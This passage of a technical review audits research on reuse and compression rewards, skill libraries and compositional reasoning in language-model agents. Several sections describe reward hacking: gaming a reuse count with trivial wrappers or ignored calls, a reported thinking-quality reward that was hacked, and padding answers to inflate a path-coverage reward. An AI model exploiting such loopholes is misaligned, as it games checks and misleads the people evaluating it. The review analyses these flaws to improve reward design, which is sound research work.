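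| Training | Agent cooked the food again (% of these games) |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 12 |
| Length baseline | 94 |
| ReuseRL | 1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that effective compression has to capture structure and not just length. But the length penalty doesn't favour the mistake of cooking food again and burning it, since that takes an extra step and forfeits the entire reward. They attribute the mistake to a bias towards cooking that the length baseline triggered. GRPO may then have preserved this bias, because a group in which every attempt burns the food produces no update against it.

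If so, one unlucky training run could have caused the failure. The paper reports an average over three independent runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points for the length baseline. The three runs may be repeated tests of one trained agent, because that deviation seems small for three separate training runs, and the paper describes the larger models in a later experiment as evaluated over three seeds. If they are separate training runs, bad luck is an unlikely cause, because the same failure would have had to happen three times.

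### Easy games and hard games

Four-fifths of the cooking games are simple, with one room and one ingredient. The rest are hard, with six rooms and two ingredients that the agent has to both cut and cook. ReuseRL solved 99.8% of the simple games with or without the buffer, but only 9.0% of the hard ones with the buffer and 18.5% without it.

Xu and colleagues explain that the buffer fills with successes from simple games. At the final success rates, only about six of its 256 attempts would come from hard games. The dictionary then consists mostly of phrases for simple recipes, and alternating between cutting and cooking still takes many bits to encode. This explanation is incomplete, because a single batch would contain the same small share of hard successes on average. But a single batch has fewer examples, so fewer phrases save enough bits to enter the dictionary. Removing the buffer may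 therefore also reduce the advantage of the simple routines.

The length baseline appears to have done much better on the hard games. It failed about 360 of the 1,000 games, about 244 of them by cooking food that was already cooked. Those 244 were all simple games, because hard recipes always require cooking. That leaves at most 116 failures among the 200 hard games, so it must have solved at least 84 of them, or 42%.

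On these figures, ReuseRL's lead over the length baseline comes entirely from simple games, and mostly from one trap, cooking the food again. If the length baseline had solved the 244 games in which it did this, it would have scored about 88%, more than either version of ReuseRL. Cooking the food again is still a real failure, and ReuseRL avoided it. But the plain length penalty worked better on the hard games, which need the longest combinations of familiar steps.

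### Countdown and the random alphabet

In this version of Countdown, the agent gets three or four numbers and performs one operation at a time. It can undo its last operation or start again, and it has 30 steps. Each skill is defined by the operation and whether each number is near the target, smaller or larger. For example, with a target of 54, subtracting 28 from 80 is a subtraction with one larger number and one smaller number. There are 24 such skills, plus one for undoing and one for starting again.

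ReuseRL scored 11.9 points above task reward alone, and the length baseline accounts for 8.6 of them. To test whether the remaining 3.4 depend on meaningful skills, the researchers randomly assigned each action to one of the 26 skills and kept the assignment fixed during training. The score fell to 75.23%, which is 6.8 points above task reward alone but 1.8 below the length baseline. This is the best evidence that the dictionary contributes something beyond brevity, since the same method did worse than a length penalty when the skills were meaningless. It also counts against the idea that the gain comes from a gentler penalty, though fewer phrases recur with random skills, so the penalty was probably closer to the plain length penalty.

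The result depends heavily on the buffer. Without it, the agent scored only 0.5 points higher than an agent trained on task reward alone. It had almost stopped restarting puzzles, doing so in just 0.1% of its successes, so it could not recover from a poor first operation.

Xu and colleagues argue that the dictionary taught the agent reusable solution patterns, such as a large subtraction followed by a division. Multiplication and division did make up 10.9% of its operations, compared with 6.8% for the length baseline. They also claim that only ReuseRL with the buffer made the agent finish more puzzles with these operations, but by their own counts the length baseline finished 39 puzzles that way and ReuseRL finished 37.

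The researchers repeated the Countdown comparison with larger models:

| Parameters | Task reward only (%) | Length baseline (%) | ReuseRL (%) | Lead over length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68.46 | 77.02 | 80.37 | 3.35 |
| 3 billion | 74.28 | 76.79 | 77.99 | 1.20 |
| 7 billion | 79.98 | 86.10 | 87.08 | 0.98 |

ReuseRL came first at every size, but its lead over the length baseline shrank to about one point. With ReuseRL, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points lower than the model half its size. The researchers used a larger buffer for the bigger models but otherwise kept the same training settings, which may not have suited every model equally well. Differences like this can change scores by more than one point, so the comparison needs several training runs at each size. TextWorld-Cooking and Countdown both draw their test problems from the same mix as their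 training problems, so neither shows whether the dictionary helps on a different kind of problem.

### Who chooses the skills

Researchers have to write a new alphabet of skills for each environment. The experiments used five for ALFWorld, ten for TextWorld-Cooking and 26 for Countdown. If the alphabet is too fine, few sequences recur, but if it is too coarse, the dictionary treats different strategies as the same. The ALFWorld alphabet, for example, cannot distinguish heating a potato from cooling it, so the method relies on the task reward to reject the wrong action.

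This is the earlier problem of choosing a description language. The choice matters, because the random alphabet lowered the Countdown score by 5.1 points. Xu and colleagues designed their alphabets knowing what each task required, so some of the structure that ReuseRL appears to discover may come from the designers. Any sensible description of the ALFWorld chores would include finding, carrying and placing an object, so it is unsurprising that several of ReuseRL's phrases match skills in SkillRL, which keeps an external library of written skills. A stronger test would fix one alphabet in advance and use it in several environments.

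### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues support the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a relative of the Occam bound. PAC-Bayes bounds allow a larger gap when the learned object was less probable under a distribution fixed in advance. Here the object is the dictionary, and a dictionary that takes D bits has probability proportional to 2^(−D).

Suppose the dictionary comes from m successes drawn independently from one fixed policy. Dividing their bound by the bits per phrase gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

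average phrases per future success ≤ average phrases per success in the sample + (U / log₂ n) × √((D ln 2 + ln(m/δ)) / (2m))

where n is the number of phrases in the dictionary, and U = D/m + T log₂ n is the most bits that a single success can take, including its share of the dictionary.

The eight-phrase dictionary from the ladle example takes 41.5 bits. If 256 successes average four phrases each and δ is 0.05, the bound guarantees that future successes will average no more than 17.5 phrases. With 10,000 successes, the limit falls to 6.3. In practice, the bound's conditions don't hold exactly, because training keeps changing the policy and the buffer mixes successes from several versions of it.

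Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem justifies the penalty as a way to improve generalisation. But the theorem doesn't cover the success rate, because failed attempts don't enter the calculation. For example, an agent might only be able to find an object, pick it up, carry it and put it down. If its dictionary contains that routine as a single phrase, every future success will take exactly one phrase, even if the agent fails every task that requires cleaning, heating or cooling.

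## Libraries of functions and lemmas: whether stored parts are used again

ReuseRL uses its dictionary only to calculate a penalty, and the agent still types every command itself. In library learning, an agent stores functions, lemmas or skills from earlier work so that later solutions can call them. This saves effort only if later tasks need the stored parts.

The best-known early system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It alternated between solving programming tasks and searching its solutions for shared code, which it stored as new functions that later functions could call. According to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), this let DreamCoder learn to write code for complex text-editing and drawing tasks. Many newer systems use a language model to write the functions instead.

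### When a stored function pays for itself

DreamCoder and several of its successors look for the library that minimises

total size = size of the library + Σ size of each solution when rewritten to use the library

This is a two-part code in which the library is the model and the solutions are the data. Suppose the same five lines of code, 50 tokens in all, appear in several programs. Storing them as a helper function takes 90 tokens, because the definition also needs a name, parameters and a short description. Each program then needs 2 tokens to import the helper and 8 to call it:

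| Programs that need the code | Tokens if each has its own copy | Tokens with the helper | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 10 | 500 | 190 | 310 |

The helper pays for itself at the third use. Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, use the same calculation to build a library for drawing the layouts of analog chips. They score a candidate function by

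tokens saved = uses × (tokens replaced − tokens in a call) − tokens in the definition − 2 × programs that import it

which gives 310 for the last row of the table.

### LEGO-Prover: lemmas that helped only once

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. Some of its processes write proofs and request lemmas that might help. Others try to prove those lemmas, store them, and revise them to make them more widely useful. Its developers reported record results on miniF2F in 2024 and said the system was building up reusable skills.

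Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked whether LEGO-Prover reused its lemmas. They counted a lemma as directly used if its exact text appeared in a successful proof, and also recorded when only its name appeared. A lemma counted as reused if it appeared in at least two proofs. Over three runs on the full miniF2F test set, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o mini produced 189 successful proofs. Of these, 13 contained the exact text of a retrieved lemma, and 47 contained a lemma's name. No lemma's text appeared in two proofs. One lemma's name did, but in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's correction program then replaced, so the final proof didn't depend on it. Another 84 proofs, written with GPT-4o and o3-mini, showed no reuse by text or by name.

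The developers had argued that many lemmas help as examples to adapt, even if no proof copies them. To test for this looser kind of reuse, the auditors calculated the smallest share of a lemma's tokens that must be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear within a proof. If 15 of a lemma's 20 tokens appear in the proof in the right order, the share is 25%. Extra tokens in the proof don't increase the share, since a lemma is usually a small part of a proof.

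Some overlap between lemmas and proofs is inevitable, so they compared the retrieved lemmas with others that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to closely match at least one proof, which suggests that the model adapted them. But they were no more likely than the others to match two proofs. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

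The remaining question is why LEGO-Prover had looked better than its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which turns an English proof into a formal one without a library. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts. But LEGO-Prover also spends computation on writing lemmas, and the auditors estimate from the cost of model use that each of its attempts takes about six times as much computation, or 14 times with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

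| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The advantage disappears when computation is equal. The results for the two stronger models are imprecise, because 10% of the test set is only about 24 problems. MiniF2F may also contain few problems that need the same lemma, in which case even the lemmas in a good library would rarely be reused. The auditors propose building a test set around a known library to show whether the problems or the system causes the lack of reuse. They also suggest that prompting may not be enough, and that reinforcement learning with a compression-based reward could be worth trying.

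### What to minimise when rewriting code

Reuse was much more common when researchers started with related programs and selected for compression. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, a system that moves the shared parts of working programs into a library. It groups similar programs in threes and asks a language model for several joint rewrites of each group. It keeps the rewrite with the smallest total size, provided every program passes at least as many tests as before.

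They measure size as description length, using the probabilities that a language model gives to the code. This can rank programs differently from a token count. If 40 tokens of ordinary code take 1 bit each and 20 tokens of cryptic code take 4 bits each, the cryptic version has fewer tokens but takes 80 bits instead of 40. They wanted to avoid the hard-to-read code produced in Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program.

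One experiment on six collections of 30 competition programs compared description length with token count and cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of paths through a program. Choosing rewrites by description length also lowered the other two measures, but choosing by either of the others did not minimise description length. Description length was therefore the best single measure of the three in this experiment, though lower complexity and fewer tokens do not by themselves make a library useful.

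With eight candidate rewrites per group, description length fell by 47% and the share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points. Programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once, so the others must have averaged nearly eight uses. Single-use functions can remain because Librarian selects among complete rewrites, and a good rewrite may include a few functions that would not reduce description length on their own.

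In a small human study, four judges compared pairs of rewrites for 19 cases. Description length agreed best with their preferences, and token count was a reasonable substitute. The judges had helped write the paper, although they did not know the scores. The researchers chose pairs that included the rewrites with the highest and lowest perplexity. This made the differences in description length as large as possible, which may have favoured that measure over the other two measures.

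A better test of a library is whether it helps with new problems. The researchers added Librarian's sampling and selection to an earlier library learner, ReGAL, and tested both versions on held-out tasks using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rose from 49.3% to 69.9% at drawing simple shapes and from 90.2% to 94.7% at manipulating dates. The new version had five candidate libraries to choose from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing by description length. Testing a library picked from the five at random, or by token count, would help to show that.

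Rewriting whole repositories was much harder. Coding agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini increased the description length of the code in every case listed, sometimes to several times the original. Some agents wrote a library and imported it, then wrote the same code again instead of calling the library.

### SCAFFOLD: compacting a web agent's skills

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to an agent that performs tasks on websites. Its skills are short programs, such as one that filters search results by price. A language model writes a skill only when at least two similar successes support it, and the skill must then work on a held-out example. New skills can call older ones. After each round, the researchers train the agent to imitate its successful attempts, including its choice of skills.

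Every second round, the system compacts its library. If two skills lead to the same result in at least 90% of test cases, it keeps the shorter one. If the same sequence of three or more actions appears in at least three skills, it can turn that sequence into a separate skill. It also deletes skills that the agent has not used for two rounds. Each change must reduce the total size of the library and the rewritten successes without lowering the success rate on validation tasks.

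After five rounds, the library had 181 skills with compaction and about 470 without. Many of the extra skills were near-duplicates, such as several ways of logging in. The share of skills that at least two tasks used was 64% with compaction and about 21% without. Most of this difference comes from having fewer skills that were not reused, since the number of reused skills was about 116 with compaction (64% of 181) and about 99 without (21% of 470).

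Compaction did improve success rates, though less than other parts of the system did:

| Version | WebArena (%) | VisualWebArena (%) | New sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42.7 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Without compaction | 39.6 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| Without skills that call other skills | 36.4 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| Without training on its own successes | 34.7 | 28.4 | 34.0 |

The new sites covered jobs, travel and government services, and the agent had trained only on other kinds of site. Compaction added 3.5 points on these sites and 3.1 on WebArena, so it helped about equally on both. The full system's results varied by about a point across three runs.

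A simpler explanation is that the agent finds the right skill more easily in a smaller library. He, Zhang and colleagues did not compare compaction with deleting the least-used skills to leave 181. That control would serve the same purpose as the length baseline for a reuse reward. Merging and deleting accounted for 76% of the skills removed, so deletion alone might achieve much of the gain.

In another test, the agent trained on one website and worked on a different one. Its average success rate was 35.9%, compared with 16.6% for SkillWeaver, an earlier system whose skills store details of specific pages. Logging in and filtering results work similarly on many sites, but the advantage was smaller when sites had little in common. This comparison tests the whole system, not compaction alone.

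### Rewarding the use of stored skills

SCAFFOLD compresses its library but doesn't reward the policy for using it. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't reward use either, although it trains with reinforcement learning. A stronger model writes short pieces of advice, called skills, based on the agent's successes and failures. The agent reads the relevant skills before each task and is trained using GRPO, with a reward only for success. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training.

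SkillRL succeeded in 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the skills, but their agent had also learned from worked examples written by the stronger model. Without those examples, it scored 65.2%, below ordinary GRPO. Comparing SkillRL with an agent trained on similar examples but without a library would show how much the skills contribute.

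In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) do reward reuse. Their agent solves pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and can save functions from the first task for the second. It earns 1 point for solving the second task, and 1 more if it uses a saved function to do so. The agent also earns an extra point on the first task if both attempts succeed, which rewards it for writing a function that proved useful.

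They compared this with a version that had the same library but only task reward, and also tested the trained agent with its library emptied. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks:

| Training and test | Tasks solved (%) | Scenarios with all three solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| Task reward and reuse bonus | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |
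| Reuse bonus, library emptied for the test | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |

The bonus raised the share of tasks solved by 2.2 points and the share of complete scenarios by 5.3 points. Emptying the library hardly changed the share of tasks solved but lowered the share of complete scenarios by 5.9 points. So at test time, the stored functions mostly made successes cluster in the same scenarios, as one would expect if a working function solves all three tasks and a faulty one fails on several. They also saved about four steps per task.

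This is some evidence that adding a reuse bonus can work better than using task reward alone. But Wang and colleagues averaged three evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The bonus also shortened attempts, so a length penalty might have produced a similar gain, but they didn't try one.

### How to game a reuse count

A large bonus for reuse can make the agent choose a worse method. Suppose it can solve the second task from scratch 95% of the time, or use a saved function that works 60% of the time. If a success earns 1 from scratch and 2 with the saved function, the average reward is 0.95 from scratch and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 with the function. The agent therefore gets more reward from the method that fails more often, even though the bonus is given only for successes.

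If the designer rewards every call to a stored function, the agent can also raise the count without reusing anything valuable. It can store a trivial wrapper, such as a function that only adds two numbers, and call it for every addition. It can split the five-line helper into five one-line functions, so that ten programs make 50 calls instead of ten. Or it can call a function and ignore the result. These are predictions, and the researchers did not see an agent learn these tricks, but the lemma name in LEGO-Prover's discarded step shows how a call with no effect can be counted.

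Penalising the total size of the library and the solutions removes much of this incentive. With the same token counts as before, each one-line function takes 50 tokens to define. The five definitions and their 50 calls and imports then take 750 tokens, compared with 190 for the original helper and 500 for copying the code. A pointless call also adds tokens, but a large enough bonus would outweigh the penalty. The designer can detect these calls by deleting each one and checking whether the solution still works, much as NanoProof prunes tactics from proofs.

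Removing the whole library tests whether the stored parts matter. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) points out that when training rewards only success on the task, it is unclear whether better results come from better skills or a better model. Removing the library helps to separate these two explanations, but an agent trained to rely on stored functions may do badly without them because the situation is unfamiliar. A fair comparison therefore also needs an agent trained without a library and given the same amount of computation.

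A library can pass these checks and still be too specific. For example, storing the complete answer to a problem saves tokens if that problem appears often enough in training. Testing the library on held-out tasks reveals this. Chu and colleagues accept a function only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it. In held-out chip layouts, the learned functions supplied 53–66% of the calls that built the layout, and the library saved 69–80% of the tokens.

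Four AI agents also tried to design new layouts, either with ReLay's library or by writing the geometry directly. The three strongest agents completed about as many of the 43 tasks with the library as without it, but the library cut their cost per completed task by 64–77%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, completed 58% of the tasks with the library and 5% without it. The library includes hand-written functions as well as learned ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much the learned functions contributed.

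## Rewarding the composition of known steps

A library is useful only to an agent that can combine its parts, and an agent can know every part without being able to do that. Suppose a model has learned two operations on strings, f, which removes repeated neighbouring letters, and g, which adds the string's mirror image to the end. Given "aab", f returns "ab" and g returns "aabbaa". One test of compositional generalisation is to have the model practise f and g only separately, then ask it for g(f("aab")), which is "abba". The order matters, because f(g("aab")) is "aba". A harder test is to have the model practise pairs of operations, then give it chains of three or four.

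A designer can encourage composition by setting problems that require combining known steps and rewarding only the correct final answer. This is ordinary task reward with a different choice of problems. The designer can also reward visible use of the steps, such as writing the intermediate string "ab". An attempt that fails at the last step then gets some credit, but so does a model that writes "ab" and then ignores it.

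Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that systematic compositional generalisation rarely appears under standard training without extra pressure or structure. Two members of that group built a reward to supply that pressure.

### Scoring an answer against a path of facts

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, rewarded a model for mentioning the medical facts that connect a question to its answer. They took the facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as "hydroxycarbamide may treat brain neoplasms". Facts that share an entity form a path, and each link in the path is called a hop. A language model turned each path into a four-option multiple-choice question.

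One five-hop question is about a 17-year-old girl who is struggling to eat during chemotherapy for Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. Her doctor is considering treatments to improve her nutrition and muscle mass. The right answer is that the doctor should first consider the harm some anabolic steroids can do to an unborn child. The path behind the question goes from Ewing's sarcoma through brain tumours, hydroxycarbamide (a cancer drug) and pregnancy to the steroid oxandrolone.

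The score for a chain of thought depends on how many of the path's words it contains:

coverage = path words found in the reasoning / all path words

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two words match, up to a maximum of 1.5

A separate factor reduces the score for repetitive text. The model also gets 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Kansal and Jha's trained model answered the question correctly. Its reasoning mentions Ewing's sarcoma, pregnancy and oxandrolone, but neither brain neoplasms nor hydroxycarbamide. If we count these five entities as one item each, coverage is 3/5, so in training this answer would have earned 1.02 for the path and 1.12 in total. Mentioning the other two would have raised the total to 1.6, although neither is relevant to the girl's nutrition, because the path that produced a question can include entities that aren't needed to answer it.

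This reward is only loosely intrinsic. It depends on the solution itself rather than on whether the solution succeeds, but calculating it means comparing the solution with a reference path drawn from outside knowledge, and every question needs one.

### How much the path reward added

Kansal and Jha first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate worked reasoning on 19,660 questions, then trained them with GRPO on another 5,000. The training questions had paths of one to three hops, and the 3,675 test questions had two to five. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on the test, compared with 76.0% for a version trained only by imitation on all 24,660 questions. Its lead was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, both longer than any in training.

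That comparison can't separate the path reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The tests on the smaller model can:

| Reward during GRPO | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No GRPO | 70.86 |
| Path only | 79.29 |
| Correctness only (1 or 0) | 79.46 |
| Correctness only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54 |
| Path and correctness (1 or 0) | 68.03 |
| Path and correctness (0.1 or −1) | 82.20 |
| All rewards, including similarity and thinking quality | 55.21 |

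Correctness alone accounts for 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best combination, and the path reward adds 2.7.

Even the 2.7 points are uncertain, because the two rows that combine path and correctness are hard to reconcile. A right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under the first scheme and 1.1 more under the second. Kansal and Jha sampled two attempts per question, so GRPO's standard formula gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the difference. On the printed formulas, the two schemes would produce different updates only when the wrong answer's path reward exceeded the right answer's by between 1 and 1.1. That should be rare, yet the scores differ by 14 points. Either training runs vary a great deal or something else changed between them. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the path reward's lead could be chance.

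Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding similarity to an expert's reasoning, measured by the words a response shared with a solution written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another reward scored "thinking quality", with half the score for writing more than 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". They report that the thinking-quality reward often led to reward hacking, and conclude that path reward plus correctness works better than either alternative.

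The evidence for that ranking is thinner than the conclusion suggests. In the table, the alternatives appear only in the mixture of all rewards. Similarity had its own runs only on models that skipped the imitation stage, where Kansal and Jha combined it with correctness:

| Questions used for GRPO | Correctness only (%) | With path reward (%) | With similarity reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36 | 67.51 | 68.03 |
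| 10,000 | 67.56 | 64.24 | 65.74 |
| 24,660 | 70.18 | 68.41 | 65.77 |

Similarity beat the path reward in two of the three comparisons, and correctness alone beat both every time. Thinking quality had no separate run.

The larger model's best result, 89.3%, was on five-hop questions, which Kansal and Jha take as a sign that it had learned to compose. But if every hop were a step that could go wrong, longer chains should be harder, and the version trained only by imitation also did better on these questions than its own average, at about 78%. The questions don't simply get easier with length, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on longer paths. Training on questions from the same generator may help most with long ones, or many hops, like those through brain neoplasms, may be unnecessary. Breaking down the correctness-only results by hop length would show whether the path reward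 contributes to the better scores on long chains.

### Composition from correctness alone

A correctness reward may be enough to teach composition if the practice problems require it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 string functions, including the two in the opening example. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model couldn't guess from the names what the functions did.

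They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model wrote solutions with the function's code in view, and the researchers then trained it on the correct ones with the code removed. For the next stage they split the functions into two groups, one for reinforcement learning and one for testing. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had not practised combining them. The only reward was 1 for the right final string and 0 otherwise.

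After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, under 25% of pairs, and almost none of the longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised its accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to pairs improved its accuracy on longer chains only a little. The larger gains therefore depended on both training on pairs and using reinforcement learning, and they didn't require a reward for visible steps.

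The model was still far from reliable. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would solve 73% of three-function chains. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors on these chains. Models without practice on pairs failed mostly by ignoring one of the functions or misreading the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common error was misapplying a single function.

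On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This counts against the objection that reinforcement learning only raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, like the sharpening under voting rewards. If that were so, the original model should have caught up when both got many attempts.

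Yuan and colleagues' most striking result is on Countdown, a number puzzle. They taught another copy of the model the basics of Countdown and the string task, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included pairs. A model that had trained on pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Countdown is very different from the string task, so this result is better evidence of generalisation than success on longer chains of the same functions.

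The string task is artificial, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, but a similar method works on mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one supplies a value for the other, and rewards the final answer. On chains of three problems, average accuracy was:

| Parameters | Trained on single problems (%) | Trained with pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
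| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

In these tests, the model receives the problems in the order it should solve them. The tests measure whether it can use the result of one problem in the next, which is easier than working out what steps a new problem needs.

In Countdown puzzles, the model has to choose the steps itself. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used them to separate the effect of new structure from the effect of length. They represented each solution as a tree. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved puzzles with tree shapes they had not seen in training, but they still struggled with right-leaning trees. Chains of equal depth can therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

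### Where correctness alone fails

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69% on each, but the models almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training included no composed problems, which fits their own result for single functions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) complicates that explanation, because its model could combine skills without having practised combinations. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate moving objects, with each training problem covering one skill, such as gravity or a rotating box. The results may differ because code for gravity and code for rotation can be separate parts of one program, whereas a mathematical argument has to connect its parts. The same model scored near zero when a simulation needed a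 qualitatively different kind of solution.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar limit in arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Each problem required finding either the result of several operations on a starting number or the starting number that gave a known result. The researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, using problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used problems of six to nine steps and rewarded only correct answers. The copy trained on both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. The others levelled off at about 60% and 50%, because neither learned the method it had not been trained on.

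Correctness reward also teaches nothing if the model never succeeds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget. Supervised practice on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. These figures are averages over three seeds. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuning on pairs, the supervised practice here produced most of the gain, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to teach composition.

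### The task-advantage ratio

Between never succeeding and succeeding often, a model may find wrong methods that sometimes work. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse when training favours the right steps anyway. In their model, a policy already has a set of operations and chooses one at each step. The task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step is

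ratio = P(success if the policy chooses it) / P(success if the policy chooses anything else)

Training on successful attempts provably makes the operation more likely, on average, if the ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1.

Their two-step example has a prompt that is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy has to write two digits. The checker always accepts two 1s, so the right method is to write 1 each time. But it also accepts two 2s when the prompt is 1. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and a prompt of 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which equals 1 when p is one third:

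| Starting p | Ratio for writing 1 | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 38% | 100% |

The two policies start with similar success rates, and training improves both, but the first learns to write 2s and stays stuck at 50%.

A bonus for the right step could fix this. At p = 0.25, writing 1 first earns 0.25 on average and writing 2 earns 0.375, so by our calculation any bonus above 0.125 for each 1 would make the right step the better choice. Once p passed one third, the designer could drop the bonus, because rewarding correctness alone would then favour the right step. This is the best theoretical case for rewarding visible steps, and it suggests such rewards should help weak models most. Kansal and Jha's results don't support that prediction, since their path reward did worse than rewarding correctness alone on the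 models trained without imitation. Their score may be too crude a measure of whether a step is right.

The ratio also affects how long learning takes. If every wrong step halves the chance of success, the ratio for the right step is at least 2 however long the chain is, and the number of updates grows at most with the square of the chain's length. This resembles the string task, where applying g to the wrong string nearly always gives the wrong answer. Parity is the opposite case. The policy has to multiply a hidden subset of bits, each 1 or −1, and any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one bit helps only when all the others are correct too. With 20 bits and a policy that starts by choosing at random, the ratio is about 1.000002, and learning time grows exponentially with the number of bits.

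Barzilai and colleagues assume that training changes only which operation the policy picks at each position, not how well it performs it. They leave open how to measure the ratio in real language models. One way would be to insert the correct intermediate step into some attempts and a typical wrong one into others, let the model finish each attempt many times, and compare the success rates.

### Naming facts without using them

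Kansal and Jha's formula counts words, not relations. "Oxandrolone is safe in pregnancy" would earn as much as the correct warning. (Their pseudocode describes checking whole facts, which would be stricter.) With the same five entities as before, possible answers to the question about the girl with Ewing's sarcoma would earn:

| Answer | Path entities named | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.10 |
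| Right | 1 | 0.34 |
| Right | 3 | 1.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0.50 |

If a group contained only the second and fourth answers, GRPO would reinforce the wrong one.

Needless steps can raise the score as well. Coverage divides by the number of words in the path, so extra words in the response don't lower it, and a model could list every drug and disease that seems related. The repetition penalty wouldn't stop this, because the names are all different. Repeating the question also gets partial credit, because the question names Ewing's sarcoma. In the string task, a reward for each valid intermediate string would encourage a model to reverse a string twice, which adds two correct steps without changing the result. These are predictions from the formulas, and the researchers did not observe this behaviour. The usual length baseline, which penalises length, is the wrong control here because a reward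 for naming more facts encourages longer answers. The comparison run should reward length instead.

A counterfactual test can show whether the answer depends on a step. After the model has written "ab" in the opening example, the experimenter replaces it with "cd" and lets the model continue. A model that uses its intermediate result should now answer "cddc". If it still answers "abba", it did not use the written step. Deleting a step tests whether it was needed, although the model may be able to recompute it without writing it down.

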